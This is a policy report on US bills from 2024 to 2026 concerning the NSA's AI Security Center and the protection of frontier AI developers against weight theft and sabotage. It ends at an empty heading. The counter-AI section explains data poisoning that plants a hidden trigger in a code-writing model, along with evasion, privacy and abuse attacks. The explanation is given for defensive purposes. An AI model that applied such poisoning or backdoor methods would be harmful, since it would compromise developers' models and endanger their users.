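# Bills in Congress on the NSA's AI Security Center and the protection of AI developers, 2024 to 2026

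## The NSA's AI Security Center, how a bill reaches it, and two kinds of testing

The AI Security Center is an office of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer networks. General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced the center in September 2023, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2024. Since 2024, members of Congress have proposed that it also work on behalf of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. They worry that foreign states will steal from these companies or sabotage them. The most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it.

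Some proposals would have the center study the problem or write advice, and others would have it share intelligence or host tests of new models. Two provisions became law, one in December 2024 and one in December 2025, and none of the others had passed by autumn 2026. For each proposal, it matters whether the text would let anyone test a developer's defenses by trying to break in, or would only let the NSA study, advise and examine models.

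### What the NSA does, and for whom

The NSA has two missions, signals intelligence and cybersecurity. Signals intelligence is the collection of foreign communications and other electronic signals for policymakers and the military. In cybersecurity, the agency is mainly responsible for protecting "national security systems", federal law's term for computer systems that agencies, or contractors on their behalf, use for classified information, intelligence work, military command or weapons.

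A June 2026 presidential memorandum designates the NSA director as the "national manager" for national security systems, with the power to issue emergency directives to other agencies when a serious threat appears, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*.

The NSA works with private companies by invitation, through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. The center offers NSA resources free to the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the military. Nakasone cited a 2022 case, reported by The Washington Times (2023), in which the NSA and private analysts worked through the center to stop known Chinese government hackers from breaching one of these companies.

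An ordinary AI company fits neither mission well. The NSA collects intelligence on foreigners, and the company is American. The servers on which it trains a commercial model are not national security systems. If it sells to the Pentagon, it may qualify for the Collaboration Center's help, but only as a military supplier, regardless of how valuable its model weights would be to a thief. It can also decline that help. Other companies get public warnings, which they are free to ignore. On September 8, the NSA (2026), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that China-based companies were "distilling" American frontier models, which means training their own models on the outputs of the American ones.

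### Why Nakasone set up the center

Nakasone announced the AI Security Center at the National Press Club in Washington on September 28, 2023. An NSA study had just identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge, according to Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023), an Associated Press report. The new center would bring together people already working on AI security in several parts of the agency, according to Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says*. Nakasone put it inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center.

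He said its task was to turn foreign intelligence into best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks. Defense One's *NSA to stand up AI security center* (2023) quotes him as saying the end goal was the "secure development, integration, and adoption of AI capabilities" in national security systems and the defense industrial base, the agency's usual clients. He explained that securing AI meant keeping AI systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing".

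He also spoke about theft from the companies, arguing that foreign adversaries had stolen American intellectual property for decades and would try to do the same with AI. *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023) quotes him on the need to stop them. The center would help industry understand threats to its intellectual property and work with companies to prevent them. His successor, General Timothy Haugh, made the same two points at a conference a year later, saying that the center could help protect intellectual property and defend models against misuse. The Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing republished his remarks.

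The center began with two aims, but the agency's authority covered only one of them. When the NSA (2025) introduced the center in its technical journal, it described a focal point for securing AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base, with industry as a collaborator. The bills in Congress mostly try to strengthen the other aim, protecting AI developers.

### The reorganization of 2026

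The center's place in the agency became uncertain in September 2026, when General Joshua Rudd, NSA director since March, told senior staff that he would create five "mission centers" for artificial intelligence, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence. The reorganization was due to begin in October, according to *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A former official said the new centers should be fully working by January, according to *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026).

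The accounts, which rest on unnamed officials, differ on how much the NSA's structure would change. Matishak's sources described mission centers that would replace the existing directorates. The Washington Post's report, which Infobae published in Spanish as *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), left open whether the centers would replace the old divisions or sit above them. Matishak also reported that the fate of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which includes the AI Security Center, was unclear.

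The AI Security Center seems to have survived under a different name. On May 20 the NSA (2026) was still publishing guidance as the Artificial Intelligence Security Center. On October 20 the NSA (2026) announced guidance from its "Super Intelligence Security Center" on how to prepare for incidents during the training and evaluation of models. The new name probably comes from an order President Trump gave in September, not from Rudd's plan. The order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents, as ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* explains, and the Pentagon renamed its own AI office under the same policy. The NSA's public news list through mid-November has no notice about the new name or the reorganization, so it is unclear where the office now sits. The new mission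 center for AI seems the most likely place.

The law limits what Rudd can do with the center. Section 6504, which established it in law, places it "within the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center". According to the text in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws, the director cannot close the center until three years after enactment, which means December 2027 at the earliest. He must also send the congressional intelligence committees a report with his reasons at least six months before closing it. Rudd could rename the center, but moving it out of the Collaboration Center, or dissolving the Collaboration Center, would conflict with the statute's wording.

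This is also why several of the bills assign their tasks to the center or a successor office. The duty then passes to whichever office takes over the work. Otherwise, a director could reorganize and then argue that the office with the duty no longer existed.

### From a bill to a duty

A member of Congress who wants the center to do something can introduce a stand-alone bill. The House or Senate refers it to a committee, which for NSA bills is usually the chamber's intelligence committee. If the chair schedules it, the members debate the text, amend it and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Then both chambers must pass the same wording and the president must sign it. Most bills get no further than the committee, which never votes on them.

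A bill's text has a better chance of becoming law as part of the annual intelligence authorization act. Each intelligence committee writes its own version every year to set policy for the intelligence agencies and authorize their spending, and a member can have the text of a stand-alone bill copied into it. In recent years Congress has passed the intelligence act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a larger defense policy law that it has passed every year for more than six decades. Congress passed both of the provisions on the center that are now law this way. Section 6504 was part of the NDAA for fiscal 2025. Section 6601, which directs the NSA to write guidance against the theft or sabotage of AI by foreign states, was part of the NDAA for fiscal 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense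 Authorization Act* (2026) describes Section 6601 and a neighboring provision that orders the removal of the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from intelligence systems.

Being part of the larger bill helps a provision pass, but negotiators from the two chambers have to agree on one text and can weaken or drop a provision that only one chamber wanted. A committee's approval of an intelligence bill therefore shows what that committee wants but creates no duty for the NSA.

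A bill dies unless both chambers pass it before the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. After that, a sponsor has to reintroduce the bill under a new number and start over in committee. The committees will have new chairs by then, because the majority party chooses them and Defense Daily reported that Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the November 2026 elections.

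In a law, "shall" imposes a duty and "may" gives a permission that the agency is free never to use. In Section 6504, the director "shall establish" the center and "may disestablish" it later, under the conditions above. A duty of this sort is hard to enforce in court because a private company would rarely have grounds to sue. If the NSA neglects it, the usual remedy is pressure from the oversight committees, through hearings, reporting requirements and the budget. The duty also binds only the NSA, so a law can require the agency to offer help to every frontier developer in the country, and any developer can still refuse.

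Some of the bills also contain a rule of construction, a clause that forbids a particular reading of the rest of the text and typically begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to". For example, if a bill told the NSA to identify weaknesses in AI developers' security, an official might conclude that the agency could also demand documents from developers or punish those with poor security. A rule of construction can exclude that reading. It cannot add a power that the rest of the text lacks, so it cannot authorize the NSA to test a company's defenses if the bill does not otherwise do so.

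### Defense tests and model tests

A defense test is an authorized attempt to break into a developer's networks, facilities or staff processes in the way a real attacker would. In a hypothetical test, a developer places a marked dummy file, as large as a real set of weights, on the servers where it stores its models. A few executives know about the test, but the security staff do not. The testers start with information a foreign intelligence service could easily get, such as engineers' names and the look of the company's internal emails. They trick an engineer into giving up a password, use that account to reach the storage servers, and try to copy the file to an outside machine slowly enough to avoid notice. Afterwards, the testers and the developer compare records to see how far the testers got, which alarms went off, and how long it took anyone to react.

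The military has standing teams that do this kind of work on its own programs. Section 1507 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA bars the defense secretary from eliminating certain "cyber assessment capabilities or red teams" without first giving Congress a certification, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA also has the skills. Its hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, breaks into the hardest digital targets around the world, according to Infobae. Using such skills on an American company would require the company's consent or clear authorization from Congress.

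If the testers steal the dummy file, they have proved that people of their ability could have reached the weights that day. If they fail, the developer learns much less, because a defense test can't show that a state would also fail. Testers work for a few weeks under rules that keep them from doing damage or breaking the law, while a foreign state can spend years on the same target, bribe or threaten an employee, or tamper with hardware before it reaches the building. Intelligence about how particular states operate would help testers imitate them more closely, which is the best argument for involving the NSA.

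A model test examines what a model can do, or how someone can manipulate it. The NSA has apparently run some. In the spring of 2026 the developer Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from public release because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026) relayed American press reports that the NSA had obtained access to Mythos and was testing it. By August the agency was discussing such tests with developers more generally, according to *Tim Kosiba* (Bennet, 2026), a report on remarks by the NSA's deputy director. The White House had earlier drafted an executive order that would have put the NSA in charge of classified evaluations of frontier models, but Trump called off the signing hours beforehand, after last-minute lobbying by technology executives (The Record, *NSA selects new leads for cyber posts*).

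Testing Mythos can show what a thief would gain by stealing its weights. If the model can find serious flaws in widely used software, a foreign intelligence service that copied the weights would gain that ability, which strengthens the case for guarding them. Testing a model can also help assess the risk of one kind of theft directly, by measuring how much an outsider can learn about the model, or copy from it, just by sending it questions. It cannot show whether someone could take the weights from the developer's servers, because evaluators work through an interface or on a copy the developer has given them, and do not test the locks, passwords and employees that protect the original file.

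The two are easy to confuse because "red teaming" can mean either. Network security people use the term for a staged break-in, while AI researchers use it for attempts to get a model to behave in harmful or forbidden ways. Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems* reported that in 2024 the center listed both "model testing" and "red teaming" among subjects for future guidance, with no indication of which sense of "red teaming" was meant. A bill that uses the term has to make clear whether the red team would attack the model or the company.

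## The Secure AI Act of 2024 and the section that wrote the center into law

The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act (Secure AI Act) mainly dealt with reporting flaws and accidents in AI systems. Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced it on May 1, 2024, seven months after Nakasone announced the AI Security Center. Its last section would have written the center into law and had it run a research test-bed, a secure computing environment in which approved researchers can examine AI models. By the end of the year, Congress had enacted a shorter version of that section without the test-bed.

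Most of the bill concerned civilian agencies. Sections 3 and 4 of the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have given the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 180 days to start adding AI weaknesses to its National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws. CISA would have done the same for the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program, a reference list it sponsors. Within a year, the two agencies would also have opened a public database of AI security incidents, such as an outsider manipulating a model, and AI safety incidents, in which a system puts people or property at risk. Reporting would have been voluntary and open to companies, academics and civil society groups. CISA would also have worked with the NSA and NIST to encourage better practices in the AI supply chain, where one risk was the use of foreign or remote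 workers to label training data.

### The research test-bed

Section 5 gave the NSA director 90 days to establish an AI Security Center inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. Nakasone had already established one there, so the section mattered mostly for the functions it listed. The most ambitious was to provide a test-bed, available to academic and private researchers at a subsidized price and to other federal agencies at cost.

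Suppose a university group wants to know whether outsiders can get a commercial model to reveal private data from its training. Under the bill, the group could apply to the center and, if the developer agreed, study the model in a secure environment. It could then publish its findings, and the director could restrict publication only as far as necessary to protect classified information or proprietary information about the model. The exception for proprietary information might have been broad in practice, because a good study of how a commercial model reveals private data would contain a lot of such information.

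The bill made the developer's consent a condition throughout. It required the director to set up mechanisms, "including potential contractual incentives", to ensure that independent researchers could use commercial models, but only those that vendors had volunteered. It did not specify the incentives, but the NSA might, for example, have offered better contract terms to a vendor that supplied its model. A developer could still refuse, and would lose only the incentive.

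The bill also left open whether a developer would hand over a model's weights or only let researchers send the model questions. With the weights, researchers could examine the model's internal workings and try modifying it. But this would create another copy that a foreign intelligence service could try to steal, perhaps on computers the developer did not control. The bill required a "secure environment" but set no standard for it.

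All of this was model testing, which outside researchers would have done. Section 5 did not authorize the NSA or the researchers to try to break into a developer's network.

### Counter-AI techniques

The center's second task was to write guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence" techniques. The bill defined these as ways to extract information about an AI system's behavior or characteristics, or to learn how to manipulate the system, in order to "subvert the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of that system or an adjacent one. In computer security, an attack on confidentiality exposes secret information, an attack on integrity changes data or behavior, and an attack on availability stops a system from working.

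Data poisoning is a good example. Suppose an attacker wants to sabotage a model that writes software and learns that its developer trains it on public code. He uploads thousands of programs in which a harmless-looking comment always comes just before a security hole. The trained model writes sound code until a user's file contains that comment, and then it reproduces the hole. The attacker never enters the developer's network, so better passwords and firewalls would not stop him. Useful guidance would tell developers how to check the origin of their training data and look for such hidden triggers.

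The bill listed three techniques besides data poisoning. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that the system misreads it, for instance by putting stickers on a stop sign. Privacy-based attacks extract training data or details of the model. In an abuse attack, someone plants false information in a source the system consults.

The definition less clearly covers someone who steals model weights in an ordinary break-in. It could be read that way, because the weights determine how a model behaves, so a thief who copies them has arguably extracted information about its "characteristics" and has certainly breached confidentiality. But the sponsors seem to have meant something narrower. In *Warner, Tillis Introduce Legislation to Advance Security of Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* (2024), Senator Mark Warner's office equated counter-AI with "adversarial machine learning", the study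 of attacks on models, and added that these attacks often look nothing like conventional hacking. Tricking an engineer out of a password and copying a file is conventional hacking. Congress removed most of the doubt in 2025 by amending the law to add guidance against theft by foreign states.

The center's other named functions were to promote secure ways of adopting AI to the NSA's usual clients, managers of national security systems and the defense industrial base, and to coordinate with the AI Safety Institute, a NIST office. A final clause allowed "such other functions as the Director considers appropriate".

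### The case the sponsors made

In a one-page summary, *The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, Warner and Tillis (2024) argued that the government's methods for tracking software flaws would miss some of the flaws in AI. Citing NIST, they wrote that AI systems are more opaque than ordinary software, that their failures are harder to reproduce, and that nobody can easily predict how they will fail. They also pointed to aviation, where reporting incidents had helped create a culture of safety.

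In September, Representatives Deborah Ross of North Carolina and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, introduced a House companion with the same main provisions. According to Ross's office, Beyer argued that AI systems are open to unusual attacks, including attempts to corrupt or leak data, and that reporting would help developers fix the weaknesses quickly. Ross wanted rules that dealt with the risks without holding back innovation.

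Three organizations endorsed the Senate bill in the press release from Senator Mark Warner's office. IBM praised the bill for building on voluntary programs and asked Congress to fund them properly. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued that no company could handle AI security alone and that developers should share what they knew. Only ITI, a technology trade association, specifically welcomed the NSA center.

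The sponsors said little publicly about foreign spying. The release, the summary and the House announcement did not mention foreign governments stealing American companies' models, although Nakasone had given that as a reason for the center. The sponsors were concerned with weaknesses in AI systems generally, including those in hospitals or power companies, and the NSA part of the bill reflected that.

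### From the Secure AI Act to Section 6504

The Senate sent the bill, S. 4230, to its Commerce Committee, according to AGORA's *Secure A.I. Act* (2024). Warner had a quicker route for the NSA part because he chaired the Intelligence Committee. On May 22, three weeks after he introduced the Secure AI Act, that committee voted 17 to 0 for its fiscal 2025 intelligence authorization bill, S. 4443, which included the center in Section 505. None of the adopted amendments listed in the committee's accompanying report, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), created the center, so it was probably in the draft that Warner and the vice chairman, Marco Rubio, brought to the meeting. The report describes Section 505 in one sentence and mentions only one function, the test-bed.

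The text in AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024) is nearly identical to the Secure AI Act's. The drafters moved the definition of counter-AI into the section and changed a few connecting words. The committee also added the provisions on vulnerability databases and incident reporting to the bill as Section 510.

Section 504 of the intelligence authorization bill, which had no counterpart in the Secure AI Act, told the president to issue procedures for AI vendors to report attacks and misuse to the government, and for agencies to brief vendors in return. According to AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 504* (2024), these briefings could cover "potential or confirmed foreign exploitation of their systems" and hostile foreign plans. The president had to write the procedures, but no agency had to give a briefing. Even so, this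 might have been the bill's most useful AI provision for a commercial developer, because a briefing could warn it that a particular intelligence service was approaching its engineers, while guidance would only cover how attackers generally work.

The House and Senate intelligence committees then negotiated a final version, which went into the fiscal 2025 NDAA. The House passed the NDAA on December 11 by 281 to 140 and the Senate a week later by 85 to 14, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA*. President Biden signed it on December 23. Section 505 became Section 6504 in the final version and was much shorter.

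| Provision | Secure AI Act, May 2024 | Senate intelligence bill, June 2024 | Section 6504, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish the center within 90 days, in the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offer researchers a test-bed, with access to vendors' models by consent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Write guidance against counter-AI techniques | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Promote secure adoption for national security systems and the defense industrial base | Yes | Yes | Yes |
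| Coordinate with the AI Safety Institute | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perform other functions the director considers appropriate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for closing the center | None | None | Three-year wait and a report to Congress |

The enacted section kept the bill's wording for the functions it retained and added only a clause on closing the center. The 90-day deadline fell in March 2025, when the center had already existed for well over a year.

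### Why the test-bed disappeared

The negotiators gave no public reason for dropping the test-bed. Their explanatory statement, in the Congressional Record (2024) for December 17, mentions neither the test-bed nor the center. It refers to a classified annex that describes the "scope and intent" of the committees' decisions, so the reason may be there.

The statement also orders the executive branch to comply with "all direction" in the two committees' earlier reports. The Senate report mentioned the test-bed, but that probably does not restore it, because the mention was in a description of what Section 505 would do, and the report gave its instructions to agencies in a separate part.

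The negotiators may have dropped the test-bed because of its cost, since the NSA would have subsidized the researchers. Politics is another possible reason. Section 505 required the NSA to use resources provided under Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and by December Donald Trump had won the presidential election after promising to repeal the order. The negotiators may also have had no particular objection to the test-bed, since they cut nearly everything else on AI from the Senate bill, including the threat briefings and the incident database. The section on the center is the only one in the U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) with artificial intelligence in its title.

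The center seems to have mattered more to the Senate than to the House. The House Intelligence Committee's *Turner and Himes Praise Bipartisan Intelligence Authorization Act* (2024) listed eight of the committee's priorities in the final act without naming the center. In *Warner Praises Passage of the FY25 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2024), a release from his office, Senator Mark Warner named the center and said its purpose was "to advance AI security research". That description fitted the version with the test-bed better than the one Congress had just passed.

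The rest of the Secure AI Act expired with the 118th Congress on January 3, 2025, as did Ross and Beyer's companion bill and many other AI bills. AGORA lists the Senate bill as defunct. The NDAA had looked like the last chance to pass any of these bills in 2024, but the final text left many out, according to the National Law Review's *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025). The test-bed provision reappeared in 2026 in the Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027.

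### What Section 6504 offers a commercial developer

Guidance is the one clear benefit of Section 6504 for a commercial developer with no defense work. The clause on counter-AI guidance doesn't specify an audience, so the center can write for any company and publish the result. It was already doing this before the law passed. Federal News Network's *Here are the key tech workforce provisions in the 2025 intel authorization* (2024) reported that the center had issued its first unclassified guidance, on deploying AI systems securely, earlier that year. The clause on secure adoption does not directly help such a developer, because it covers only the NSA's usual clients.

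Suppose the developer finds signs that foreign hackers are trying to steal its weights and calls the center. The staff can send it whatever they have published, but Section 6504 does not require them to share intelligence about the hackers, examine the developer's records or send anyone to help. The section also gives the center no power to inspect the developer, require reports from it or impose penalties.

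The center could do more only under the clause about "other functions". A director could probably use that clause to have the center meet regularly with frontier developers and give them unclassified warnings, much as the Collaboration Center already does with military suppliers. Federal News Network reported that NSA officials wanted closer ties with the leading AI companies.

A test of a developer's defenses would be much harder to justify under the clause, even with the developer's consent. The clause lets the director choose what the center works on, but it probably doesn't give the NSA a power it otherwise lacks, especially one as sensitive as breaking into an American company's network. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, and here those items are writing guidance and promoting good practice. The budget doesn't supply that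 power either, because under Section 6105 of the same act, authorizing money for intelligence work does not authorize any intelligence activity that the law does not otherwise allow.

A model test with the developer's consent is easier to justify, because the center may need to try an attack on a model before it can write good guidance against it. Nothing in the enacted text forbids the center's own staff from examining a model that a developer has agreed to share. An opponent could object that Congress considered a test-bed for this kind of work and left it out, but the provision that the negotiators removed was a duty to host outside researchers.

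## The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act of 2025, House and Senate versions

Section 6504 required the center to write about attacks on AI models but did not clearly require it to help developers stop foreign states from copying their models. On June 11, 2025, less than six months after the section became law, Representative Darin LaHood introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, H.R. 3919, to fill that gap. LaHood, an Illinois Republican, chaired the House Intelligence subcommittee on the NSA. His cosponsors were Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, and the leaders of the House select committee on China, Republican John Moolenaar of Michigan and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois.

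The bill would have the NSA director, acting through the center or a successor office, develop an "AI Security Playbook" of strategies to defend the most dangerous AI systems from theft. In November, Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a bill with nearly the same name, but much of its content is different.

The House sponsors introduced the bill mainly because of China. In *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025), published by Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, Rep. LaHood accused the Chinese Communist Party of "aggressively targeting" American AI. The sponsors also claimed there was evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used illegal distillation to steal insights from American models, but they did not present it there. LaHood told Fox News in *Rep. LaHood says new AI bill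 directs NSA to create 'security playbook'* that most experts would put the United States ahead of China in AI, "but not by much".

### What the playbook would contain

The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) sets out five elements. The NSA would identify potential vulnerabilities in advanced AI data centers and among the developers able to build the most capable systems. It would concentrate on weaknesses that ordinary companies don't have, or have in a milder form. For example, a bank can keep its most sensitive records on a few machines that hardly anyone touches, but an AI developer has to load its model weights onto thousands of chips to serve its customers, and its researchers need to work with the weights every day.

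The NSA would also identify which components or information would help a thief most. Model weights are an obvious example, and the bill also includes "core insights" about how to train, run and engineer advanced systems. A developer might spend a year trying ten training methods to find one that works. A rival that learned which one worked could skip most of that year without copying any files. An engineer could simply remember the method, so securing the developer's servers would not be enough to protect it.

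The playbook would also need to include strategies to detect, prevent and respond to cyber threats. This requirement is the closest to ordinary security advice, and the bill gives it one line, with no detail about what the strategies should cover.

The other two elements concern the government's role. The NSA would identify any security levels that would require "substantial involvement" by the government in developing or overseeing advanced AI. It would then analyze what form that involvement would take, and describe a hypothetical project to build such AI in a highly secure government environment.

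### What counts as theft, and of what

The playbook would protect "covered AI technologies". These are advanced AI systems, private or public, with capabilities that the NSA director determines would pose a grave threat to national security if a threat actor acquired them. The bill's examples are systems that match or exceed human experts in areas such as biological weapons, cyber offense, persuasion, research and self-improvement. Anthropic's Mythos would probably qualify because of its skill at finding security flaws, but an ordinary customer-service chatbot would not.

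The bill has no threshold based on a model's size or cost. This lets the director keep up as the technology changes, but a developer could not tell from the law whether its model was covered. Because the bill imposes no duties on developers, the uncertainty does little harm. It would matter much more if Congress copied the definition into a law that did impose duties.

The bill defines "technology theft" just as broadly, as any unauthorized acquisition, replication or appropriation of these systems or their components, by any means. Its examples include hacking, disloyal insiders and side-channel attacks, in which a spy infers secrets from signals such as a machine's power use or response time. They also include the "exploitation of public interfaces", which seems to cover the distillation that the sponsors accused DeepSeek of. Distillation needs only a model's answers, so stronger data center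 security would not stop it. The playbook would also need advice on spotting suspicious accounts and limiting what a model reveals.

The bill defines "threat actors" as nation-states and "other highly resourced actors capable of technology theft". The definition does not contain the word "foreign", so it would cover a rich criminal gang and, read literally, a rival American company.

The bill's main gap is that it does not require the playbook to cover sabotage. A state could set a developer back without stealing anything, by corrupting its training data or cutting the power to its data center. Some of the bill's wording is broad enough for the NSA to discuss sabotage, but the playbook's stated purpose is defense against theft, and the director could limit it to that. The omission is odd because advocates of the bill worried about both theft and sabotage. MacKenzie's *New Bill Would Create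 “AI Security Playbook”* announced that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had endorsed the bill. It also cited research by the firm Gladstone AI, which found that attackers could steal weights from the top American developers and that relatively cheap sabotage could disable those developers for months.

### The classified and public parts

The playbook would include an unclassified portion with "general guidelines and best practices". It would also contain detailed methods and intelligence assessments, which the NSA could put in a classified annex. The split makes sense because if the NSA published that an intelligence service recruits engineers through a fake headhunting firm, that service would close the firm and start looking for the leak.

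But the split could also keep the most useful material from the people who need it. The bill would not require the NSA to show the annex to any developer or help a developer's security staff get clearances. A head of security without a clearance might read in the unclassified portion that foreign services recruit insiders, which he would surely know already, but never learn about the headhunting firm.

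The bill also would not require the NSA to send the unclassified portion to anyone, only to make it "suitable for dissemination". Within 90 days of enactment, the director would send the two congressional intelligence committees a progress report with an outline of the unfinished sections, and within 270 days a final report. The final report would include an unclassified version suitable for people in the private sector, a publicly available version and, if the director wished, a classified annex. Requiring separate unclassified and public versions suggests that the sponsors expected some of the unclassified advice to be too sensitive to post online.

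The bill sets no deadline for the playbook itself, though the director would almost certainly need to finish most of it before writing the final report. It also authorizes no new money, so the center would have to do the work with whatever budget it had.

### Why a visit is not a defense test

The director would have to "engage with prominent AI developers and researchers" while writing the playbook. His staff would review industry documents on AI security, including preparedness frameworks and scaling policies, which are companies' own rules for what safeguards to adopt as their models become more capable. The staff would also interview experts, hold roundtables and panels, and visit facilities where companies develop AI. Another clause exempts these meetings from the federal law on advisory committees, which often requires open meetings and public records that would deter most companies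 from discussing their weaknesses.

The NSA would also have to collaborate with a federally funded research and development center that has studied how to secure AI models against nation-states. These centers are private organizations that do long-term research for the government. RAND, a think tank that operates several of them, is the obvious candidate because it published a long study on protecting model weights in 2024.

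These duties would have NSA staff visit developers' buildings but not test their security. Suppose five of them visit a data center. The company knows when they are coming and chooses who shows them round. They see the guards and the badge readers, and they ask the head of security who can copy the weights. He says that twelve engineers can, with a second person's approval for each copy. The visitors can judge whether this rule is sensible, but they can't tell whether a former contractor's account still works or whether the second person approves every request without reading it. Testers would try the old account and send a suspicious request.

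The bill's stated purpose for engaging with developers is to "assess and anticipate the capabilities" of advanced AI that bear on national security. Visits for that purpose would be closer to model tests than to security reviews. If a developer offered the NSA access to an unreleased model, officials could reasonably say that trying it was a good way to assess what it could do. But the bill does not require the NSA to test any model, or a developer to supply one.

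The duty to identify vulnerabilities "among advanced AI developers" is also a weak basis for testing developers' defenses. An official could argue that the surest way to find a weakness is to try to exploit it, and that the bill's list of methods is only a list of examples. But all the listed methods involve reading, talking or looking around, and Congress would be unlikely to authorize an intelligence agency to break into American companies without mentioning it. The NSA can also identify the weaknesses that developers have in common without finding out which company has which. With a developer's consent, the NSA might be able to arrange a test under some other authority, but not under this bill.

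Developers would not have to cooperate. The bill gives the NSA no right to enter buildings, demand documents or question employees. A developer that had just suffered an embarrassing break-in could decline a visit, and the playbook would then rely on what other developers had disclosed.

### The hypothetical government project

The elements on government involvement rest on the plausible idea that a company may need things only a government has to defend itself against a major intelligence service that will spend years and large sums on one target. A company can defend itself against ordinary criminals, and one with very good security might defend itself against some states, but it cannot, for example, check a job applicant against classified intelligence. RAND's study had divided defenses into five security levels according to the attackers they could stop, and the bill's phrase "levels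 of security" may come from that study.

Under the bill, the NSA would say which levels, "if any", require substantial government involvement. For any that do, it would describe how a government project might reach them. The description would have to consider the protection of weights, personnel vetting and security clearances, access control, counterintelligence and emergency plans, among other things. For example, researchers with clearances might leave their phones at the door of a guarded building and train models on computers with no internet connection.

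The idea was already circulating in Congress. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as humans across the board. H.R. 3919 is far more modest, since it asks only for a description of a government AI project. Its sponsors said very little about the clause. Their announcement refers to "potential United States secure development pathways", which few readers would recognize as such a project. Fox News reported the clause in plain terms, but none of the remarks it quoted from LaHood were about it. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, also highlighted the clause in June 2025.

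The argument for including the analysis is that the government may one day want such a facility quickly. According to MacKenzie, independent experts estimate that the United States is years away from being able to protect weights against well-resourced state attackers. If a developer trained a model in the meantime that could help design a biological weapon, officials would have to decide within weeks where to keep it, and they would decide better if they already had a plan.

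Most objections are to where the plan might lead. ModernAction's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, an unsigned guide for people who want to write to their representatives, raises the concern that the playbook could be an early step toward greater government involvement in AI. This could happen if the NSA concluded that only a government facility could protect a certain kind of model, because a president would then find it hard to leave that model with a company. The NSA might also have an interest in reaching that conclusion, since it would probably get much of the work.

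There are several reasons to fear the project itself:

- It could be slow. Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign citizens, who generally cannot get a security clearance. If the move into a guarded facility cost a year, it might cost the country the short lead that LaHood wanted to protect.
- A government that controlled the most capable AI in secret could use it for surveillance or against its political opponents. Researchers, journalists and most members of Congress would have little chance of finding out.
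- China might see the project as a race for military dominance and try harder to steal from it or sabotage it. With the best models in one place, it would also know where to look.
- The facility might not be secure. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, copied a huge archive of the agency's own secrets in 2013.

The bill includes a rule of construction stating that nothing in the paragraph on security levels authorizes or requires "any regulatory or enforcement action" by the government. That paragraph covers government "oversight" of AI as well as development. Without the rule, the NSA might find that models above a certain level needed oversight, and an official might treat that finding as permission to begin oversight.

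The rule does less to answer fears about a government project. It applies only to the paragraph on security levels, not to the one on the hypothetical project, and building an AI system is neither regulation nor enforcement. The NSA cannot build the facility under this bill because the bill requires only a description and provides no authority or money for anything more. A later Congress could read the description and fund the facility.

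Coyle (2025), in *Review*, a sympathetic post on a blog about industrial security, thought the bill's lack of regulatory authority and new spending would remove much of what might worry Republicans. He hoped for later regulation, suggesting that a future Congress more open to it could use the playbook as a starting point for mandatory AI security requirements. The rule of construction could not prevent that either, because it governs only how people read this bill.

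The objection that the study could lead to more government control is reasonable, but it is not a very good reason to drop the study. A government that panicked after a major theft could take over a developer's work whether or not the NSA had written about takeovers beforehand. The analysis might even help opponents of a government project, if an honest description showed how slow and expensive the project would be.

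### The Senate version

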